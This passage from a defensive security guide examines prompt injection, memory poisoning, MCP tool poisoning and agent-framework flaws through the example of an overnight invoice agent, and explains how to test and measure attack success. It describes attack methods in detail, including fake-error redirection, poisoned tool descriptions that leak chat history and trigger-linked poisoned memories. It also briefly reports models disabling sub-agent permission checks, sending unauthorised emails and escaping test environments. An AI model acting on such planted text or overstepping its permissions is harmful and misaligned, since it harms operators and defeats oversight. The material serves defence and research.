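| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper reports an overall rate of 69.9 per cent for GPT-5.1, but the model's five individual rates average about 60 per cent. For the invoice agent, the intent hijacking and tool chaining columns matter less than the others because they cover attacks by the user. They would apply if a dishonest employee set the agent's nightly goal.

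In one task injection case, a user asks the agent to read a web page. The page sends the agent to a colleague's inbox for missing information, and the inbox leads it to a page the attacker controls. That page shows a fake error and presents changes to the company's Slack workspace as the fix. By the time the agent reaches the harmful action, the action appears to be part of fixing a problem with the original job.

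Objective drifting needs no explicit command. In the researchers' example, a user tells a shopping agent to choose cheap products, but the product descriptions it reads keep promoting a brand instead. A supplier could try something similar on the invoice agent by remarking in email after email that delivery charges never appear on the order and that small differences are routine. If the agent noted these remarks, it might gradually come to pay invoices that only nearly match an order.

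The gain over one-shot injection varies widely. The rise from 62.5 to 79.9 per cent applies only to GPT-4o and only to task injection. Llama's rate rose by 36 points and GPT-5.1's by 19, while Gemini's hardly changed and Claude's stayed at zero. The one-shot message was also a fixed template, while the longer attack adapted to the agent, so some of the gain may have come from better writing rather than from the extra length.

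Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on GPT-4o and Qwen 3. The attacks' success rate rose steeply as the researchers allowed more attack turns. For task injection, it reached about 80 per cent against GPT-4o after five turns and levelled off at about 90 per cent against Qwen 3 after three. Extra rounds of revision raised it less. But each additional turn gave the attacker another chance to show the agent hostile text, so the experiment measured the effect of more hostile texts, not of a longer job. No attack had more than 20 turns. The simulated attacker could also watch the agent's actions and responses, whereas an outsider emailing the invoice agent would learn little until a payment arrived.

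### Run length and the number of attacks

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at run length more directly in *INFUSE*, which tested 19 models on software tasks that contained planted instructions. They recorded how many steps each model took when nobody was attacking it, then compared this with how often attacks succeeded. Using unattacked runs avoids inflated step counts, because a hijacked agent may take extra steps to carry out the attacker's instructions.

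Models with longer average runs tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers then removed the differences between models and examined 21,532 runs to see whether each model was easier to hijack on tasks that took it longer. That correlation was approximately zero.

If length itself caused hijacks, a model should have been hijacked more often on its longer tasks. The pattern across models probably reflects other differences between them. For example, a model that reads every file and tries to satisfy every request it finds will take many steps and also obey many planted instructions. Giving it shorter tasks would not change those habits. The comparison also covers only about 15 models, so a correlation of 0.50 is hard to distinguish from chance.

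The result is consistent with the rise that Jiang and colleagues found, because in their experiment more turns also meant more hostile texts. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agent one attack per run, however long the task was. Together, the studies suggest that the number of times an agent reads hostile text matters more than the number of steps it takes. An agent that spends ten hours on files only its owner can edit might face less risk of injection than one that spends ten minutes on the open web.

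Neither study tested a run as long as the invoice agent's night. Nguyen and colleagues limited each task to between 20 and 60 steps, and half the limits were 30 or lower. The invoice agent makes five or six passes through the loop for each email, or more than 2,000 in total. By then the harness may have replaced the original conversation with a summary several times. An effect that appears only after hundreds of steps would not show up in the INFUSE data, and the researchers say their figures do not establish what a longer run causes.

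### Memory poisoning and delayed triggers

An attack can also affect an agent with a memory long after the agent reads it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, models the agent's work as a series of sessions, each with one task. The attacker can alter something the agent reads in one session but cannot change the user's requests, the memory software or later tool results. The benchmark checks the sessions for actions that carry out the attacker's objective.

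*Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses the term "sleeper memory poisoning" for an attack that plants text for an agent to save in its memory. The attack works only if the agent saves the text, the memory system keeps it, a later task retrieves it, and the model acts on it. At the time of the attack, only the agent's memory is affected, but the saved entry can later influence how the agent handles files, runs code or uses its other tools.

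Stored text can cause harm even when it isn't an instruction. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent reads an email, some code and a product description, each containing a hidden remark about the user's habits. The memory system stores the remarks as the user's preferences, and together they make it seem normal to upload files without checking them. Later, the user asks the agent to post each line of a text file online. One line contains a social security number, and the agent posts it with the rest.

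Resistance to planted commands may offer little protection against planted facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection in the benchmark, but 39 per cent of the memory poisoning attacks on it succeeded. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A detector that scanned incoming text for malicious instructions worked well against task injection, cutting the attack success rate for Qwen 3 from 93 to 7 per cent. Against memory poisoning, it cut the rate by only 4 to 13 percentage points for five of the six models, though it halved the rate for GPT-4o. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

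An attacker can deliberately delay the effect of planted text by attaching a trigger, a condition that must be met first. For the invoice agent, the trigger might be a particular supplier's name or an invoice above a certain amount. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack in which the poisoned memory has no effect until a later request contains the trigger and causes the memory system to retrieve it. A security test that ended with the session in which the agent read the text would count the attack as a failure. An investigator looking into a diverted payment might search that night's emails and find nothing, because the hostile one arrived weeks earlier.

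A false note also gives the attacker repeated chances without further work. If the invoice agent rereads its notes before every email, the model reads one planted entry 400 times a night. These attempts are far from independent, since the same model is reading the same entry each time, so putting 400 into the formula would be a mistake. But the surrounding text changes, and the entry may eventually appear beside an invoice that makes it persuasive.

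### Summaries and sub-agents

Summarising hours of work gives a long-running agent some protection against prompt injection, but attackers can get round it. *MemPoison* reports that selective memory systems often discard a crude injection as unimportant, store its parts as separate entries, or paraphrase away the exact words meant to trigger it. The researchers overcame this by joining the trigger and the malicious content into a single statement in which each part depends on the other, so a system that tries to preserve the meaning is more likely to keep both.

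A summary can also make planted text more convincing by omitting its source. Suppose the invoice agent reads in email 119 that a supplier has changed banks. A short summary might record the change as fact, without mentioning that the claim came from an email. Once the harness discards the original email, the model can't tell that a stranger made the claim, which is now written in the model's own style. Ye and colleagues found that planted passages were much more effective when they imitated a model's own reasoning. That is a reason to worry about summaries, although their experiment did not test them.

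Sub-agents create a similar problem. If the invoice agent hands a long attachment to a sub-agent, it gets back a short report and may never see the original text. A hijacked sub-agent could put the attacker's instruction in that report, and a sub-agent that resisted the instruction could still repeat a false claim without naming its source. The invoice agent might then act on the report with permissions the sub-agent lacked. A hijacked main agent can also assign the attacker's task to several sub-agents, none of which has seen the email that started it.

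There is little evidence on how often injections spread like this. None of the attack types in AgentLAB tests it. Anthropic's automated audit of its models' behaviour looks for misconduct in general, and the company acknowledges that its coverage of multi-agent work and very long tasks is relatively thin. Anthropic's monitoring found very rare cases where Claude Mythos 5.1 launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and no attacker was involved. An operator should still check that a sub-agent cannot have more access than the agent that started it.

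### Nobody watching

If email 119 hijacks the invoice agent during an eight-hour night run, the agent will work on the remaining 281 emails for more than five and a half hours before anyone arrives. It could add more false notes and draft more payments in that time. A person watching the work might have stopped it after the first odd tool call. Wang and colleagues report that their defence flagged most multi-step attacks near the first hostile step, early enough for an operator to intervene, but an overnight alert is of little use if the agent keeps working until somebody reads it.

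Attackers can also retry more safely when no one is supervising the agent. Anthropic argues that real attackers are worse off than Shade partly because each attempt increases the chance of detection. That is true only if someone notices the failed attempts. When the invoice agent ignores a planted paragraph, pays the genuine invoice and marks the email as done, no one on staff learns of the attack, so the sender can try a different version the next night.

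Unusual behaviour is also harder to interpret afterwards, because agents sometimes exceed their instructions without any attacker involved. Anthropic observed that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Someone reviewing the log of an overnight run would have to work out whether a strange action came from a planted instruction or from the model exceeding its instructions on its own.

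An agent working alone also has nobody to ask. A clerk who received email 119 during the day could ask the finance manager whether the change of bank details was genuine. An agent that receives it at night has to decide for itself whether to believe the sender, unless it has instructions to set such emails aside.

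## Securing the software, tools and credentials around the model

Penetration, unlike a hijack, does not require deceiving the model. An intruder might exploit a bug in the code that runs the tools, find a control panel with no password, steal an access token, publish a malicious add-on or edit a configuration file that the harness trusts. Some of these routes involve the model, but only to open a web page or pass on an odd piece of text.

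### Framework flaws that turn a tool argument into code

Developers often build an agent on a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to its tools. A flaw in one framework can therefore affect many agents. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) published research on two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework.

One of them, CVE-2026-26030 in the public catalogue of software flaws, was in a search feature. The researchers demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework pasted that word between quotation marks in a line of Python code, then ran the line to filter the hotel records. If the "city" contained a closing quotation mark followed by more Python, the framework ran that too. This is the same mistake as in SQL injection, except that the model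 passes on the attacker's text.

The framework's developers had added a check that rejected code containing any of a list of dangerous names. The researchers found dangerous names that were not on the list, which let them use a single prompt to start a program of their choice on the machine running the agent. The flaw affected agents that used the Python package before version 1.39.4 and relied on the search feature's in-memory store with its default settings. Version 1.39.4 accepts only a short list of safe operations.

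The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, affected the .NET version of Semantic Kernel before 1.71.0. The framework lets an agent run Python in an isolated container in the cloud, and a helper function copies files from the container to the machine where the agent runs. A developer had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. An injected prompt could make the model write a malicious script in the container and copy it to the Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time somebody signed in. The fix removed the marking and added a check on the destination for developers who call the function from their own code.

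Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. For the invoice agent, that includes the order number, which the model copies from a stranger's email. The lookup tool should reject any value not in the company's order-number format and send the rest to the database through a parameterised query. Neither precaution depends on the model noticing that something is wrong.

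Updating the framework fixes a flaw but doesn't show whether anyone has already exploited it. The researchers advise operators to search the affected machine's records for the whole period when it ran the vulnerable version. If the agent's process started a command line during that time, for example, the operator should suspect an intrusion and replace every credential the agent could reach. Operators may have only hours to install an update. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* reports that a decoy server recorded a scanner probing for a flaw in another framework, PraisonAI, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw was disclosed.

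### Control panels that trust the local machine

Many developer tools have a control panel that accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. This keeps out strangers on the internet, but an agent that browses the web from the same computer can let them in. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described such an attack, called AutoJack, on AutoGen Studio, a control panel for building and testing agents.

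AutoJack combined three weaknesses. The panel accepted connections only from pages on the local machine, but a page opened by a local agent's browser could pass that check. The part of the panel that starts tool servers required no login, even when the developer had switched on authentication for the rest. It also took the command for starting a server from the request's web address and ran it without checking it. If an agent on the developer's machine opened an attacker's page, a script on the page could connect to the panel and run any program under the developer's account, without the model having to follow any instruction on the page.

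The flawed code never reached a packaged release, so it affected only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its public source code before a change labelled b047730. That change made this part of the panel require a login and stopped it from taking commands from the web address. Developers of other panels may have made the same assumption about local connections, so an operator should put a login on every panel and run any browsing agent under a separate user account or on a separate machine.

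### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, so that developers don't have to write a separate connection between each agent and each service. A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server, and any harness that includes an MCP client can use them. The protocol's main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

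A connection works as follows:

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts.
2. The harness puts these entries in the prompt so that the model knows what each tool does and how to call it.
3. When the model issues a tool call, the client forwards it to the server.
4. The server carries out the request, and the harness appends the result to the prompt.

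Suppose the invoice agent uses one MCP server for the mailbox and another for the accounting system. The company then trusts the developers of both servers with its mail and payments, and lets them write text that goes into the agent's prompt every night.

A server can run remotely or on the agent's own machine. A client starts a local server by running a command, usually one from a configuration file. An intruder who can edit that file can make the client run a different program without involving the model.

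### Tool poisoning

The model reads tool descriptions as guidance, so an attacker can plant instructions in them. The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025, and published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, six days later.

The researchers connected an agent in Cursor, a programming application, to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, and Cursor did not tell the user. In the new description, the attacker claimed that all WhatsApp messages had to go through a particular phone number, with the user's earlier messages attached. The next time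 the agent sent a message, it sent the user's chat history to the attacker.

The agent never called the fact tool. The tool's description was enough for the attack to work, because the harness puts every tool's description in the prompt. Sandboxing the attacker's server would have made no difference, and the stolen messages left through WhatsApp, which the user had approved. Cursor asked for confirmation before sending, but the dialog box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting, while the chat history was hidden past the right-hand edge.

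The researchers also stole the user's contacts by planting instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message. This was slightly harder than poisoning a tool's description, possibly because models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which a poisoned description takes effect only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you".

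In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) used a composite scenario to show how the technique could work in a finance department. A team's agent uses an outside company's MCP server to check suppliers' bank details. An update keeps the tool's name but changes its description, which now instructs the model to include a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices with each check. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the server passes the summary to the attacker. Every action is within the agent's permissions. Microsoft reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026.

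### What has been fixed since

Some products now prevent a tool's definition from changing without review. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that company workspaces use a frozen copy of the tool list approved by an administrator. Changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them, and new tools are off by default, but administrators are not notified when a tool changes. For plugins in ChatGPT's public directory, OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes regular automated checks, with the old definition staying in use until the new one passes. Neither protection covers the code on the developer's server, which can change without review.

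The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require clients to ask for approval again when a server's tools change. A server can announce the change, but the announcement only prompts the client to fetch the list of tools again (*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, 2026). In November 2026, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee reported on eight MCP clients and scanners in *SchemaCaps*. They found no evidence that any of the eight asked for new approval when a tool began to accept more inputs, but could not settle the question for two of them.

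A new input to a tool can weaken security restrictions even when it looks like a routine improvement. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an argument that lets the agent choose which program interprets a command. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would have passed the update. But a company that had written its command restrictions for one interpreter could no longer rely on them.

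The protocol's maintainers have done more to prevent the theft of access tokens. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), clients have had to specify since June 2025 which server each token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain a token meant for another server. The July 2026 revision requires clients to check which login service issued a response and bars them from reusing one service's client credentials with another.

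An operator also cannot assume that somebody will approve each dangerous call. A server can label a tool as destructive or read-only, but the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) call these labels hints, because a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90 per cent of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 popular open-source applications and development kits that use such tools, 32 have no approval step unless someone adds or enables one. Each side tends to rely on the other. One server's developers, for instance, turned off its confirmation step by default, reasoning that clients ask the user.

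Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications, and in 61 per cent of the pairs the tool could run without a person's approval. If every application asked for approval before running any tool not labelled as safe, that figure would fall to 5 per cent. But the applications would also ask about 83 per cent of the harmless tools sampled, up from 33 per cent, and users who see that many requests may stop reading them.

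### Pinning and reviewing tools

The company can start by pinning its tools, which means recording the exact version of each that somebody has reviewed and refusing any other. The reviewer should read each tool's description as carefully as the agent's standing instructions, and in its raw form, because invisible characters can hide text that the model still processes. If a tool's server runs on the company's own machine, pinning should also fix the server's code and the packages it depends on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, suggests testing unvetted tools in a sandbox before giving them access to real data.

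Pinning would have stopped the change of description in the WhatsApp demonstration, but the number of approvals it requires depends heavily on the server. Ameur and colleagues examined 565 updates to 39 public MCP servers and counted how often a company that pinned every definition would have had to reapprove an existing tool. Popular third-party servers would have required about eight reapprovals per update, and the official reference servers about one every three updates. The researchers propose requiring reapproval only when a tool's schema allows something new, which would have cut the total from 2,004 to 645. However, that rule ignores changes to descriptions, so it would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack. The invoice agent needs only two servers, so the company can manage the approvals needed to pin both completely.

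A review can miss malicious code, and pinning cannot stop the operator of a remote server from changing what a tool does while leaving its definition the same. The company should therefore prefer servers it can run itself. Pinning also delays security fixes. An agent pinned to a Semantic Kernel version older than 1.39.4, for example, would have remained vulnerable. So somebody needs the authority to review and install an urgent update the same day.

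### Short-lived credentials

The invoice agent needs to read mail, look up orders and draft payments to accounts already on file. The company can issue tokens for those tasks when the night's run starts and have them expire when it ends. If the accounting token doesn't allow edits to supplier records, the accounting system will reject any attempt to use it to change a supplier's bank details, even by an intruder who has taken over the harness or a thief who has copied the token.

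The thief can still draft payments until the token expires, and so can a hijacked agent, because the accounting system accepts the token as valid. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but require more frequent renewal, and an intruder who controls the program that issues the tokens can get new ones. Giving an agent permissions only while a particular task needs them is an open research question, according to the Frontier Model Forum, partly because much of the value of agents lies in recurring work.

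### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a container or virtual machine, from which a program can reach only certain files and services. The program that opens the invoice agent's attachments is a good candidate for one, since a malformed PDF might exploit a bug in it. The company can run it in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection, give it one attachment at a time and accept only text back. An attacker who took over the program would then have no direct route to the mailbox or the accounting system, although the extracted text could still contain a planted instruction.

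Any tool that moves data across the sandbox boundary can undo the sandbox's protection, as the file-copying function in Semantic Kernel did. Operators should list those tools and restrict which files each can read and where it can write. They should also test the sandbox, because AI models got out of test environments in 2026.

### An allowlist for outgoing connections

An allowlist for outgoing connections lists the destinations the agent's software may contact, and a firewall blocks the rest. The invoice agent needs to reach the mail server, the accounting system and the service that runs its model. If a malicious package got into the harness and tried to send the company's tokens to an attacker's server, the firewall would block the connection. The allowlist should cover the MCP servers as well as the harness, because a local server is a program with its own network access. Microsoft's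 *MCP03*, a guide to tool poisoning, gives similar advice.

An allowlist doesn't restrict what the agent sends to a permitted destination. In the WhatsApp demonstration the data left through WhatsApp itself, and in the finance scenario it went to a server the company had approved. If the invoice agent used an outside service to check bank details, the company would have to allow that service. The harness should then restrict each request to the supplier's name and account number, so that the agent couldn't include a summary of thirty invoices.

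### Secrets outside the model's reach

The last measure is to keep passwords and tokens out of the context window and away from any code the model can run, as Anthropic did when it redesigned its hosted agent service. The model requests an action without a credential. A small separate program, called a proxy, checks that the request is allowed, adds the credential and forwards it. An injection then cannot make the model reveal the mailbox password or copy it into the notes file, because the model never had it.

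The proxy itself becomes a target, so it should run under a separate account and do nothing else. It also cannot determine why the model made a request. If a supplier's email leads the invoice agent to pay the same invoice twice, the proxy will add the credential to both requests.

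## Testing an agent against prompt injection

Even after securing all this software, a company has to attack its own invoice agent to find out how easily an email could hijack it. It can build a copy with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, connect it to a fake mailbox and a fake accounting system, and send it hostile emails. VentureBeat, a technology news site, points out that the model developer's published figures are no substitute for this test, because they come from the developer's own environments and instructions.

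### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a test whose design researchers still use. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker's goals, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment. The bank has 16 tasks and nine goals, which makes 144 test cases, and the four environments together have 629. In each case, the attacker's text is planted in something the agent reads while doing the task. A short program then checks the simulated accounts for changes, such as whether money has moved. The team avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

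AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The third measure, attack success rate, means little without the other two, because an agent that refused to open any email would score zero. A weak model can also look secure because it falls for the injection but then fails to carry out the attacker's task. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent each harmful goal as an ordinary request from the user, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that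 it resists injection.

The benchmark also has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the planted text has overwritten. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack. A company that tests its agent with email 119 should therefore leave the genuine invoice in place.

### The procedure

For the invoice agent, a test could go as follows:

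1. Fix what the attacker controls and knows. Here the attacker can send emails with attachments, but cannot edit the payment-rules file or the manager's goal.
2. Choose harmful goals close to the agent's real work, such as changing a supplier's bank details, paying an invoice twice or writing a false rule in the notes.
3. Run each task with the planted text and again without it, keeping everything else the same.
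4. Allow many attempts at each goal, and let the attacker revise the text after seeing what the agent did.
5. Score the agent's actions by inspecting the accounting system and the notes file, then score the final report it gives the finance manager.
6. Record how many genuine invoices it handled correctly in both kinds of run.
7. Repeat the test after every change of model, instructions, tools or permissions.

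The attacker's knowledge can change the result. In AgentDojo, a planted message that addressed the model by the wrong name succeeded about half as often as one that used no name. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, gave participants in a public competition more information than most outsiders would have. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing the planted text and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Operators should also test against attackers who know more than they expect real ones to know, since a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails when the information leaks.

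The choice of attack goals matters for a similar reason. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code, so a test full of such goals makes the agent look more secure than it is. Dziemian and colleagues chose goals related to the agent's task. In one scenario, the attack tried to make an agent sorting email mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

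That scenario also shows why a test should score the agent's final answer. The user sees a normal summary and has no reason to look further. In 32 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply met further conditions, including that it gave no sign of the attack. An operator should record the two results separately, because the agent has still taken the harmful action even if it reports it openly, although staff then have a better chance of reversing it.

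Where a language model has to do the judging, its mistakes can distort the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is:

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. False alarms distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a judge that wrongly counts 1 in 100 failures as successes will produce a measured rate of about 1.1 per cent.

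### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

The easiest test is to replay a published list of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against this in 2024 because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They intended others to add new attacks to their framework, AgentDojo, but many later studies used only the ones that came with it.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model that resisted AgentDojo's attacks much better than its predecessor had. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks, which they tried on the remaining office tasks. The strongest original attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, though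 they had not been designed for them.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) finds the same weakness in newer agents. Its fixed injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4 per cent of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the range rose to 31 to 95 per cent. Some of that rise comes from the extra attempts rather than from better injections, but the extra attempts less easily explain why the agents' ranking changed. One agent went from 0.59 to 95 per cent, while another went from 2.05 per cent to the lowest rate of the seven. A buyer comparing those two agents on the fixed injections alone would have preferred the one that was more vulnerable to an attacker who could revise them.

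A fixed list of attacks is still useful after an update, because if an attack that used to fail now succeeds, something has got worse. An operator could start with attacks that beat the most resistant models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, these were particularly likely to work on weaker models too, whereas attacks developed on weaker models did not transfer to more resistant ones in the same way.

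### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The most thorough demonstration is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had originally reported success rates near zero. The researchers used four methods, choosing whichever they expected to work best against each defence:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal values to work out which changes of wording make the desired output more likely. The researchers considered this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.
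- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes a text, receives a score and tries again, and training adjusts the model towards what scored well.
- In a search attack, a language model rewrites the more promising earlier attempts, and a second model scores the results. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario.
- In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

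The table covers the eight defences that the researchers tested with the search attack on AgentDojo tasks. Every row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard one, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Search attack | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 100 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | Delimiters separate trusted from untrusted text | 28 | 99 | 75 |
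| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21 | 95 | 73 |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained on examples of injection | 5 | 96 | 73 |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15 | 90 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26 | 94 | 72 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0 | 71 | 39 |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28 | 90 | 59 |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares tool calls | 0 | 89 | 58 |

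The other four defences did no better. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks. RPO, a specially optimised prompt, failed against 98 per cent of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96 per cent of gradient attacks. Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed against every attack, as did StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word. The attack got past this check every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy.

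The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it was useless as a measure of that model's security. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios with no defence and in 47 to 81 per cent with one. PIGuard looks like the best of the detectors, but the Gemini agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar drop on a newer model. PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent, and newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time.

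In each of the 29 scenarios that both the human competitors and the automated search attempted, at least one competitor succeeded. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. A company that tests only with an automated attacker will probably miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. For example, their search attack used a detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the invoice agent could not see. But the stranger could rehearse on a private copy of a public model and detector, and in the scenarios where the search succeeded, it typically took between 14 and 46 queries to get past a defence on Gemini. The researchers also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, since most of the chosen attacks could not have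 worked against them. The study is strong evidence against the 12 defences, but we can infer little from it about fixed-plan designs.

### One set of results, several rates

Suppose the company's testers make ten attempts at each of five harmful goals, with these invented results:

| Harmful goal | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | None |
| Pay an invoice twice | 7th |
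| Write a false rule in the notes | 2nd, 4th, 5th, 6th, 8th, 9th, 10th |
| Pay more than the order allows | 3rd, 9th |
| Put a rival's prices in a payment reference | None |

The company could truthfully report a success rate of 0, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, depending on how it counts. Ten of the 50 attempts succeeded, so the rate per attempt is 20 per cent. At least one attempt succeeded for three of the five goals, so the rate per scenario is 60 per cent. Within three attempts, the testers had achieved two of the five goals, or 40 per cent, and within one attempt they had achieved none.

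Converting one of these rates into another requires knowing how the successes were spread across the goals. The rate per attempt would be 20 per cent whether all ten successes fell on one goal or each goal had two, but the rate per scenario would be 20 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. The rate per scenario also depends on how many attempts the testers made, so it can't be interpreted unless they report that number.

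Published comparisons often ignore how many attempts each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreaking method scored 89 per cent and another scored 31 per cent. The first method counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had only one response. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

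Even a success rate per attempt can be ambiguous. Competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study could test an attack privately before submitting it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of all attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, submissions against one Gemini model succeeded 9 per cent of the time without the PromptGuard detector and 24 per cent with it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The competition offered prizes for the shortest successful attack, so competitors had a reason to keep resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that had already worked, which may have raised the success rate.

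An average over several goals can also hide which one matters most. CAISI found an average success rate of 57 per cent over five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to holding the user's files to ransom. With 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80 per cent. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately. In the invented results, the false rule in the notes accounts for seven of the ten successes, and the company would want to know that before deciding what to fix.

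### What a test with no successes can show

In a July 2026 test by Anthropic, professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, and none succeeded against an agent with the company's full safeguards. That does not establish a true rate of zero. As with the nightly emails, the probability of no successes in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the true rate per scenario. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

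*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 129 scenarios, this is about 2.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. The rate is the share of scenarios that ten such attempts would break, not the chance that a single email succeeds.

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a success, or about 4,700 if one succeeds. Keeping the invoice agent's yearly risk to 1 per cent would require a rate of one in 100,000, and testers would need about 300,000 trials without a success to support that claim. Some papers use a slightly more cautious method. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives an upper limit of 2.6 per cent for attacks with no successes in 144 cases, whereas dividing three by 144 gives 2.1 per cent.

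Testers learn much less from ten attempts at one scenario, which share the same task, page and goal, than from ten attempts at different scenarios. Counting Anthropic's test as 1,290 independent attempts would therefore set the limit too low, at 0.23 per cent.

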